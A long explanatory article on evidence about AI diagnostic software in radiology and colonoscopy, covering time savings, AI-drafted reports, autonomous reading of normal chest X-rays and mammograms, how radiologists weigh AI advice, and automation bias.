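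The staggered rollout allows a better comparison. In 2021, for example, one site was still waiting for the software while others had used it for more than a year. If diagnosis times changed differently at the sites that had it, the pandemic and other shared trends would be less likely to explain the difference. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the effects of AI this way, but their January 2026 paper does not yet do so.

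### Why did radiologists reject fewer flags?

On average, radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. According to the paper, this suggests that they accept negative results more readily. Part of the gap arises because flags are rare. Out of every 10,000 scans with an AI result, the software flagged 1,066, and radiologists rejected 174 of those flags. They also diagnosed a clot in 157 of the 8,934 scans it didn't flag. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, but 174 is a much larger share of 1,066 than 157 is of 8,934.

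More importantly, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rejection rate then roughly stabilised. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully.

The hospital's records can't distinguish between these explanations because they contain the software's result and the radiologist's report, but no independent judgement of whether there was a clot. Suppose the software raises 100 flags a year, and radiologists reject 30 in the first year and 12 in a later year. If 12 flags are false each year, the radiologists dismissed at least 18 real clots in the first year and may have judged every flag correctly in the later one. If 30 are false each year, they may have been right every time in the first year, but they accepted at least 18 false flags in the later one. Those patients might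 receive blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, for clots they don't have.

The fall may have other explanations. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that a hospital might encourage agreement with AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The software's display also improved during the study. The yearly rates are simple averages across sites, some of which joined later, so a changing mix of sites could explain part of the fall.

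Repeat scans give only limited evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the software's flags. Of 35,896 patients who had a first scan with AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The percentages the paper reports for rejected flags match a group of 26 patients. On the second scan, the software and the radiologist agreed that 17 had no clot and 8 had one. Those 8 rejections may have been mistakes, but a clot can also form between scans, and patients who return are not typical. As with the London contouring audit, a better test would be for blinded experts to reread a sample of scans from each year.

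The trend also differed widely between radiologists. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero, although many saw so few flags in a year that they could easily have rejected none. At the 95th percentile, among the radiologists who rejected flags most often, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and then rose to 50% by the fifth. A hospital that looked only at its average would miss this rise.

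### What uses up the saved time?

Every false alarm takes time to dismiss. At the American hospital group Northwell Health, researchers ran Aidoc's software for detecting brain aneurysms (weak, bulging sections of an artery) on 3,856 scans without showing radiologists the results. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that the software marked 101 findings that were not in the radiologists' reports. Specialists confirmed 55 as aneurysms and rejected 46. The software also missed 30 aneurysms that radiologists had found, so the radiologists could not have relied on it and read the scans less carefully.

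If checking each extra finding took three minutes, all 101 would take about five hours, or 5 seconds per scan. That is little time to spend finding 55 missed aneurysms. Software that marks more places takes longer to check. The lung nodule detector described earlier made one false mark per scan when set to find 91% of small nodules. At 20 seconds per mark, checking these would add 21 hours over the same number of scans.

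Findings can also lead to further tests. In the lung clot study, when radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, 9.4% of patients had another scan within 30 days, compared with 3.5% when neither found a clot. Difficult cases are more likely to produce both disagreement and further tests, so the disagreement itself may not have caused the extra scans. But a radiologist still has to read each one. At Northwell, many of the extra aneurysms were among the smallest, and some of those patients may need monitoring for years, which is useful if it prevents a rupture but also adds work.

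Awkward software can add delays, as when some radiologists in PRAIM had to switch between viewers. The benefit of looking at an alert is hard to measure. In the lung clot study, radiologists finished flagged reports in an average of 30 minutes when they had moved the cursor over the alert's image and 52 minutes when they hadn't. But the median saving was only 1.4 minutes, so a few very slow reports probably account for most of the difference in averages.

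Rising demand can cancel out any remaining time saving. If AI cuts the reading time per scan by 10% while the number of scans rises by 16%, the department's total reading time still rises by about 4%. Without AI, it would have risen by 16%.

### Reports drafted by AI

Newer software drafts the whole report, which the radiologist edits and signs. It could save more time than software that marks one kind of lesion, because the radiologist has less to dictate or type.

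Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago tested X-ray report-drafting software in live practice. Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, reports that documentation became 15.5% more efficient with no loss of clinical accuracy. Freeman (2025), in *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy*, quotes a Northwestern radiologist who said it was no exaggeration that the tool had "doubled our efficiency". He may have gained more than average, but the gap between the two figures is a good reason to measure time instead of asking users to estimate it.

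On 30 November 2026, Aidoc released results from a larger evaluation, which tested its experimental drafting software, First Read (announced in Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Specialist radiologists graded reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, which American radiologists use to grade each other's work.

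| | With First Read | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports the graders agreed with | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT reports with a discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray reports the graders agreed with | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray reports with a discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The 45% reduction in CT discrepancies reported in the announcement amounts to one fewer for every 50 scans. For X-rays, the reduction is one fewer for every 67. That would be worthwhile if it holds up, and hiding the source of the reports made the grading fairer. But the results are preliminary and come from the company that makes the software. "Peer review" here means that radiologists graded the reports, not that a journal reviewed the study. The comparison is also fair only if similar radiologists read similar cases in both groups.

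These results are about accuracy, so they don't show whether First Read saves time. Aidoc (2026) says that the software aims to reduce reporting time and lists automation bias among the known risks of AI drafting. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026), a doctor's commentary on the evaluation, notes that drafts must still be proven to save time without adding new oversight work. A radiologist may save little time if they check every sentence of a draft against the images, and may save a lot but miss errors if they sign it quickly. A convincing study would therefore have to measure time and accuracy in the same readings.

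Mosaic Clinical Technologies, another American company, does claim to save time. Its drafting software uses *vision-language models*, which take in images and produce text. According to the company's *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, these models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, all under a research protocol.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies reports in *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* that radiologists using the models became 27% more efficient on CT and 31% more efficient on X-rays. But in an interview with Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, the company's chief medical AI officer gave figures of 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays. A different definition of efficiency might partly explain the lower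 CT figure, because 27% more reports per hour means 21% less time per report, but the same change should have lowered the X-ray figure to about 24%. Both claims come from the company's own research, so a hospital should treat them as a reason to run its own test.

a2z Radiology AI (2026) says that its software for drafting CT reports has European certification but no FDA clearance, so American hospitals can't buy it. First Read has the FDA's "breakthrough" designation for chest X-rays, which is meant to speed up review but is not an authorisation.

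### More polyps found in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera and removes polyps, small growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can develop into cancer. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. The doctor still has to inspect the whole bowel, so the software does not remove any step of the procedure.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI software and 36.7% without it. The average number of adenomas found per procedure rose from 0.78 to 0.98.

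That is 20 more adenomas for every 100 procedures. Assuming, for illustration, that removing one takes two minutes, the extra removals add 40 minutes per 100 procedures, or 24 seconds per procedure. Doctors must also look at false marks, and laboratories have more tissue to examine. Follow-up may add the most time if doctors invite more patients back early for another colonoscopy, since each one takes a full appointment.

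Whether this extra work is worthwhile depends on how many cancers it prevents. In 22 trials with more than 19,000 patients, doctors found advanced growths or cancer in 12.7% of patients when they used the software and 11.5% when they did not. That is about 12 more people per 1,000, compared with 80 more per 1,000 with any adenoma. Many of the adenomas that were not advanced might never have become cancer.

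The American Gastroenterological Association, which publishes guidelines for specialists in digestive diseases, used this meta-analysis in 2025 and made no recommendation for or against the software. It had very low certainty about the software's effect on cancer cases and deaths, the outcomes that matter most. Removing more adenomas should prevent some cancers, but the trials don't show how many, or whether the benefit justifies the extra procedures.

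The trials may also overstate how much AI improves detection. The Polish researchers who studied whether doctors lose skill after using AI suggested that some doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have become worse at unaided colonoscopy. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used the software before.

Her own hospital, Stanford, tried the detection software GI Genius for three months in routine practice. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even without the software, Stanford's doctors found more adenomas than the average in the trials, so they may have had less room to improve. The unit stopped using it after the three months, although Zhou says the decision is still under discussion.

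## What does the human reviewer add, and when could an image be reported without one?

A reviewer can catch lesions that the software missed and dismiss its false alarms, but may also dismiss correct findings. Review therefore doesn't always increase the amount of disease found. In Europe, at least two products, ChestLink for chest X-rays and Vara's software for mammograms, are certified to report some normal images without a radiologist reading them.

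### When does checking raise sensitivity?

Suppose the software has a sensitivity of *s*. A reviewer sees each image with the software's output, rescues a share *c* of the diseased cases that the software missed, and wrongly dismisses a share *w* of those it flagged. Together, they have a sensitivity of

*s*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *s*)*c*.

Take software with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a reviewer who dismisses 2% of its correct flags. Out of 1,000 people with the disease, the software flags 900, and the reviewer dismisses 18 of them. If the reviewer rescues 40% of the 100 missed cases, the pair finds 922 people, a sensitivity of 0.922. With a rescue rate of 10%, the pair finds only 892, fewer than the software alone. To come out ahead, the reviewer has to rescue more than 18 of the 100, so *c* must exceed 0.18. In general, checking raises sensitivity only if

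*c* > *sw* / (1 − *s*).

This gets harder as the software improves. At a sensitivity of 0.95, the reviewer must catch more than 38% of the cases the software misses. At 0.99, the reviewer dismisses about 20 correct flags but the software misses only 10 cases, so even catching all 10 would not make up the loss. The cases the software misses are also likely to be hard for people, so *c* will usually be lower than the reviewer's ordinary sensitivity.

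Human review may still be worthwhile because it removes false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 screened women, 60 of whom had cancer, if the software's sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, it flags 54 of the cancers and the same 497 healthy women. A reviewer who dismisses 2% of the correct flags and finds 10% of the cancers the software missed loses, on balance, about one cancer for every 20,000 women screened. If the same reviewer dismisses 90% of the false alarms and wrongly recalls 1% of the healthy women the software passed, the number of healthy women recalled falls from 497 to 144. Many programmes would probably accept that exchange, although it harms the woman whose cancer is missed.

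Hospitals rarely know their own values of *c* and *w*, because calculating them requires knowing which patients really had the disease. The OSAIRIS team avoided this problem for contouring by deliberately adding errors, and clinicians removed 72% to 81% of them.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists combine software's predictions with their own judgement. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. The software, an academic model called CheXpert, gave a probability for each finding.

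Radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the software's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. For each finding, radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.

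The researchers averaged the estimates of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to get the reference answers. The main results cover cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its *AUC*, the chance that it assigns a higher probability of the finding to a patient who has it than to one who doesn't, was 0.85. Ideally combining the software's estimates with the radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

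Seeing the software's probabilities moved radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the software's, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve and they took 4% longer. Clinical history, which the software could not access, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The software had no effect on radiologists' average accuracy because gains in some cases roughly cancelled out losses in others. Seeing its estimate made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability near zero, but less accurate when the probability was intermediate. The estimate also tended to improve accuracy when radiologists were unsure and reduce it when they were already confident that a finding was absent.

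### Why didn't a more accurate second opinion help?

Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes by comparing the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. They described each radiologist's revised estimate with a formula that, written in terms of odds, is

odds after = (odds before)^*d* × (strength of the software's evidence)^*b*.

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the software's output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who combines independent evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1.

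In the model that fitted the data best, radiologists gave their own evidence a weight (*d*) of 0.88 and the software's a weight (*b*) of only 0.26, a pattern called automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% probability, which is odds of 0.25, and the software supplies independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 8. The correct new odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, or a probability of 67%. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist would reach only about 34%.

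Automation neglect alone would waste some of the software's help but would not make decisions worse. A radiologist who adjusts too little toward the right answer still ends up closer to it. The second mistake caused the harm, because radiologists treated the software's prediction as independent of their own judgment although both came from the same X-ray.

A radiologist might notice a faint shadow, decide that it is harmless and put the probability of disease at 5%. If the software gives 30%, largely because of the same shadow, its estimate adds little new information, because the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account. A radiologist who treats the estimate as independent evidence counts the shadow twice and becomes too suspicious. In some cases, the estimate should reduce suspicion, because the software would normally give a higher one for a shadow like that if disease were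 present.

The researchers used their model to sort the readings by how double counting would affect the radiologist's revision. The average error, measured as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference answer (0 or 1), was 0.22.

| Expected revision if the radiologist double-counts | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
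| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by each group's share, the three changes add up to almost zero, which fits the lack of an average benefit. The changes are also evidence against the simpler explanation that radiologists ignored the software, because then none of the three groups should have changed.

### Should the software or the radiologist decide alone?

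Because radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether it would be better for radiologists and the software to work separately. Their policy uses the software's probability to send each case to the software alone, an unassisted radiologist or a radiologist who sees the software's estimate. Each case goes to the option with the lowest combined cost of errors and reading time, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the software costs nothing.

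When the software predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, the software alone did best, followed by assisted radiologists and then unassisted ones. When its prediction was uncertain, unassisted radiologists did best. The assisted radiologist was therefore rarely the best choice. If missing a finding costs less than $100, the policy assigns almost every case to the software. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists handle 51% of cases, mostly without assistance. The version of the policy with the fewest errors also saves $4.90 per patient compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case.

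A hospital could not adopt this policy as it stands, because the policy deals with one finding at a time and a hospital has to report the whole X-ray. An X-ray with a low probability of a cloudy lung may still show a broken rib. If separate policies sent the lungs to the software and the ribs to a radiologist, the radiologist would still have to open the image.

The experiment also gave radiologists little chance to learn how to use the tool. They saw 50 example predictions beforehand but would not have had months of experience with it. Radiologists in the lung clot study rejected far fewer flags after the first year, although nobody knows whether their judgement improved. Radiologists who received only the uncertain cases might also read differently because they would know the cases were hard. Agarwal and colleagues leave that question to later research.

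Results from breast screening suggest that assisted reading can work better than this. Radiologists with AI found more cancers in MASAI, but they were looking for a single disease and used a different program. Part of the benefit may have come from sending the right cases to two readers.

Another limitation is that the reference answers reflect experts' judgments rather than what was eventually found in the patient. The main results held up when the reference answers were constructed in several other ways. The paper has been revised several times since 2023. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued an earlier version, by Agarwal and colleagues, as a working paper, and it does not peer-review its working papers.

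The experiment gives a hospital good reason not to assume that a radiologist using accurate software will outperform either one alone. It is weaker evidence for separating them permanently. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the same policy would assign many more cases to assisted radiologists, so better training or a better display could make it worth pairing them more often.

### Which radiologists benefit?

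In the experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with AI. A 2024 analysis of the experiment's data suggests that a hospital would find it hard to identify such radiologists and give the software only to them.

The analysis covered 140 radiologists and 15 findings. On a 100-point scale, AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these changes could noticeably alter a radiologist's ranking by average error. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

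Unaided accuracy was also a poor predictor of how much a radiologist gained from AI. The weakest radiologists seemed to gain the most, but largely because radiologists who do badly on a set of cases have often been unlucky as well as less skilled, and tend to do better on a second reading even without help. When the researchers measured unaided accuracy on one group of patients and the effect of AI on another, this pattern largely disappeared. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

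The size of the software's error mattered more. The closer its estimate was to the reference answer, the more it helped. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. If that finding holds up, feedback on their own results might help radiologists decide when to trust the software.

### What does a reviewer do besides find lesions?

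A reviewer interprets the image in light of the patient's history. A cloudy area on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while its absence makes cancer more likely. Software that receives only the image can't use that information.

In everyday practice, radiologists interpret an image together with the patient's history and previous scans, according to Danish radiologist Louis Plesner in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI*. Comparisons that give radiologists only the image therefore underestimate them. Some software now uses earlier scans as well, such as Vara's, which can analyse up to three previous screening rounds, but this may add little for some products. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) cites a Norwegian study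 of 30,724 breast screening examinations in which adding previous images did not significantly change the software's AUC of 0.93.

A reviewer can also report findings that nobody asked about. A radiologist looking for a clot in the lungs may notice a tumour, but software trained only to find clots cannot report it. Even broader software doesn't cover every finding. ChestEye, the program on which ChestLink is based, can recognise 75 findings, which make up about 90% of the abnormalities that radiologists encounter in daily work, according to DOTmed. The other 10% probably includes many rare conditions.

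Someone also has to decide whether an image is good enough to rely on. In the 227-radiologist experiment, the researchers had a radiologist identify poor-quality X-rays and excluded them, so neither the software nor the participants had to deal with them. In routine use, a blurred or badly positioned X-ray may hide a lesion and should be repeated. Software can check image quality too, but a hospital needs to know whether its product does this and what happens to images that fail.

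Finally, a reviewer decides whether a finding matters. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, a hospital evaluation of chest X-ray software, some false alarms were nipple shadows. Others may have been real but unimportant findings, such as old rib fractures. A radiologist can leave an old fracture out of the conclusion and spare the patient another appointment.

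Much of this work could become unnecessary for clearly normal images, so companies have started with those. But a person or software still has to check that the image is normal, of adequate quality and consistent with the patient's symptoms.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink comes from Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that the medical imaging firm Sectra bought in April 2026. It received European certification in 2022, according to Sectra's *Oxipit* page. The certificate is for Class IIb, the EU's second-highest risk class for medical devices. If ChestLink can't rule out every finding it checks for, it leaves the X-ray for a radiologist, as Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now* explains. Otherwise, it reports the X-ray as normal.

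A false alarm matters less in this arrangement because the X-ray goes to a radiologist, as it would have done anyway. Software that is too unreliable to diagnose pneumonia can therefore still be useful for identifying normal images. In a 2023 study by Plesner, when software predicted airspace disease, such as pneumonia, it was wrong five or six times out of ten, and he said that it could not work alone at that rate. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that in his 2024 study, a commercial product used only to rule out disease had a rate of critical misses equal to or lower than that of radiologists.

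Two studies indicate roughly how many X-rays ChestLink could clear. The first included 1,529 patients in Denmark with an average age of 69, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* gives the number of normal X-rays ChestLink cleared. The second study used 9,579 X-rays from Finnish primary care, and its figures come from Oxipit. The hospital evaluation with the nipple shadows in the table shows what can happen when software clears far more images.

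| Study | Abnormal X-rays missed | Normal X-rays cleared | Correctly cleared, as a share of all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink in Denmark | about 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 120 of 429 (28%) | 7.8% |
| ChestLink in Finland | about 10 of 4,935 (0.2%) | about 1,690 of 4,644 (36%) | about 18% |
| Hospital evaluation of another product | 2 of 64 (3%) | 346 of 458 (76%) | 66% |

In all three studies, researchers compared the software's output with radiologists' readings, so the percentages are the share of images the software could have cleared, not the share a hospital let it clear. The miss rate in the last row is imprecise because it is based on only 64 abnormal X-rays.

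The share of X-rays cleared as normal that are actually abnormal depends heavily on how common abnormalities are among the patients. In the Danish data, about 72% of X-rays were abnormal, and of the roughly 130 that ChestLink classified as normal, about 10 (1 in 13) were abnormal. In preventive screening, between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. If 5% were abnormal and the software performed as it did in Denmark, it would clear 27% of all X-rays, and about 1 in 590 of those cleared would be abnormal. "Abnormal" also covers everything from minor changes to cancer, so a miss rate is of little use without details of the findings missed.

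Oxipit reported that ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilot tests with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. Even if only a tenth of those X-rays were abnormal, 99% sensitivity would mean about 500 missed abnormalities. The claim of no clinically relevant errors therefore depends on someone having judged that none of the misses mattered. The tests were also supervised, so a radiologist could have caught a serious mistake.

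Radiologists miss things too, but estimates of how often differ greatly. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports and flagged 5,289 possible discrepancies. After two rounds of human review, only 35 were clinically relevant misses, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. Most were lung nodules. This method can't count lesions that both the radiologist and the software missed. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* cites estimates of a 3% to 5% missed-finding rate in everyday reading. A company could make its product look better or worse than radiologists by choosing between these figures, so a fair comparison has to use the same definition of a miss for the software and the radiologists.

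It is unclear how many hospitals let ChestLink report without supervision. Its certification allows sales in 32 European markets, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. In 2022, Oxipit expected unsupervised use to begin in early 2023. Oxipit says that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, has adopted ChestLink. But a hospital can also use it under supervision, as the pilot sites did, so adoption does not necessarily mean that X-rays go unread.

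If Leiden's software cleared 8% to 18% of its chest X-rays, it would clear roughly 1,800 to 4,100 a year. Assuming, for illustration, that each takes a radiologist one minute to read, this would save 30 to 70 hours a year. The saving would be larger in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

In the United States, recent products that draft reports keep a clinician in charge. Aidoc says its First Read software leaves final approval to the clinician. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that its drafting software had received the same FDA breakthrough designation as First Read (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

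### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

Autonomous reading could save more work in breast screening than in hospital X-rays because almost all screening images are normal. Vara puts the share at about 97%, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026). Vara's certification for autonomous reading covers only the most clearly normal images.

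Vara's announcement does not give a miss rate for the examinations that would go unread, but PRAIM gives some indication. Radiologists in that study found 20 cancers among the examinations that the software had tagged as normal, and screening would have missed them if nobody had read those examinations. Another 204 cancer diagnoses followed alerts that had changed a radiologist's decision. A programme could therefore miss some cancers in the unread group and still find more overall, provided that radiologists respond well to alerts in the rest. But it could use the alerts without leaving any mammograms unread, so the decision to leave some unread has to rest on the reading time saved, weighed against the cancers missed.

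The Norwegian researchers proposed sending an examination to a radiologist only if the software rated it high-risk. According to Yao and Chae, this could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening normally finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 16 missed cancers per 100,000 women.

That figure comes from old examinations and counts only cancers that radiologists had found. The net loss could be smaller, because some interval cancers might have received a high score, giving radiologists a chance to find them earlier. But radiologists would still have to recognise those cancers on the mammograms, and the study could not test whether they would. The Spanish trial described earlier is better evidence because it tried a similar arrangement on live screening and still reported finding more cancers. The number of interval cancers is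 a more important measure than the number found at screening, because it would show what happened to women whose mammograms nobody read.

### Could radiologists' time do more good elsewhere?

Reporting images without a radiologist is most attractive where patients would otherwise wait a long time. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The article proposes that software should report normal chest X-rays, with the treating clinician able to request a radiologist's review. Patients with cancer whose X-rays would otherwise wait a month would benefit if radiologists spent less time on normal images.

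The rescue formula helps estimate what would be lost without a reviewer. In the screening example, 1 in 590 cleared X-rays was abnormal. A reviewer who caught 40% of these misses would have to read nearly 1,500 cleared X-rays to find one abnormality, which would take about 25 hours at a minute each. The radiologist might find more disease by spending those hours on X-rays that the software could not clear.

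Chest radiologist Saurabh Jha argued for autonomous reading at a debate in December 2025, asking what the point of using AI is if a radiologist has to check every X-ray. Klenske (2025) also quotes his complaint that radiologists spend too much time on simple cases and too little on complex ones. In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey reports that Jha compared chest X-rays to blood tests, since a pathologist doesn't recheck an automated white blood cell count.

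Laboratories regularly test their machines with samples whose correct values they already know. A hospital could do the same for its software with a set of old X-rays, but the test would not show whether the software works on images from a new scanner or on a rare disease missing from the set.

Cost is another argument for removing the human reviewer. In April 2026, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, told a conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if the rules allowed it. According to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), he expected major savings and said that AI was better than people at spotting breast cancer. MASAI doesn't support replacement on that scale, because it removed only second readings, which American screening generally doesn't use.

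The saving on chest X-rays may also be modest. Agarwal and colleagues paid remote-reading companies between $7.50 and $13 per patient. At $10 per reading, clearing 8% to 18% of X-rays without a human reader would save an average of $0.80 to $1.80 per X-ray, before the cost of the software and its monitoring.

At the same debate, Warren Gefter, a retired University of Pennsylvania radiologist, argued that current software isn't accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays alone. In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents agreed with him, but they were not a representative sample, and radiologists have an interest in the outcome. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, said software could work alone only if it invented no findings, performed consistently across all conditions and operated under clear legal rules. Few human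 readers could meet the first two conditions, but one reader's mistakes affect fewer patients than the same fault repeated at every hospital that uses the software.

Performance can also drift when a hospital changes its scanners or its mix of patients changes. Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in mammography hardware and can return a site to having radiologists read every mammogram. It should catch a sudden fault, such as a new scanner doubling the share of mammograms the software clears.

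A gradual rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. Suppose a site leaves 10,000 mammograms unread each year, and an average of two show cancers that a radiologist would have found. If the number doubled to four one year, the site could not be confident that the underlying rate had changed, because the original rate would produce four or more by chance about one year in seven. At that original rate, reading a random 5% of the unread mammograms would find a missed cancer only about once in ten years.

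A reviewer would catch some of these failures on the day of the examination. If nobody reviews the mammogram, the woman receives a normal result, and the first sign of a mistake may be a lump months later. A programme that reports mammograms without a human reader therefore needs to link its normal results to later cancer diagnoses and combine data from many sites, since a single site would take years to notice the problem.

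## How do wrong suggestions mislead reviewers?

Wrong suggestions change where reviewers look and bias their judgement towards the software's output. In experiments with mammograms, radiologists followed wrong ratings and missed cancers that they had found without the software. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiments contained far more software errors than a clinic would normally see, so they are better evidence of how reviewers are misled than of how often this happens in practice.

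### Twelve wrong ratings

The problem first became clear for AI-aided mammography in 2023, when Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). A rating of 3 usually leads to an early follow-up image and a rating of 4 to a biopsy, so an error of one category can change the woman's care.

Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

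| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, got fewer than half right. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists but was surprised that they also affected the experts. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

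The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, because the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly unaided, the right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and the wrong ones took away about 40. Researchers need unaided readings of the same images to separate the two effects.

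### When the software misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made that comparison with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then interpreted the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit six weeks later. The software's errors were genuine, but the researchers had chosen mammograms on which it often failed. It had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

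On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

These percentages correspond to the rescue rate *c* in the earlier formula for human review, the share of missed cases that the reviewer finds. A hospital that estimated *c* from unaided readings would have expected 0.71, but the true figure was 0.39. Reviewers find fewer of these cases than they would unaided because the software's output affects how they read.

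Surprisingly, readers recalled fewer of the healthy women when the software had wrongly marked their mammograms. Median specificity on those 14 mammograms rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of them, on which the software had put three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read unaided, but only two did when they saw the marks.

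The software displayed every region that scored 10 or more, and the researchers counted some of these marks as false alarms. Readers may have taken the low scores on some of those false alarms as a sign that the woman was probably healthy.

Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone, either because of the software or because the second round always followed the unaided one. That would explain why they found fewer cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. But the recall rate fell by 32 percentage points for the missed cancers and by only 18 for the false alarms, which suggests that the missing marks also had an effect.

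### Where the readers looked

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes and counted fixations, the brief pauses when the gaze rests on one spot. On cancers the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers interpret this as less effort spent searching when the software had not highlighted the right area.

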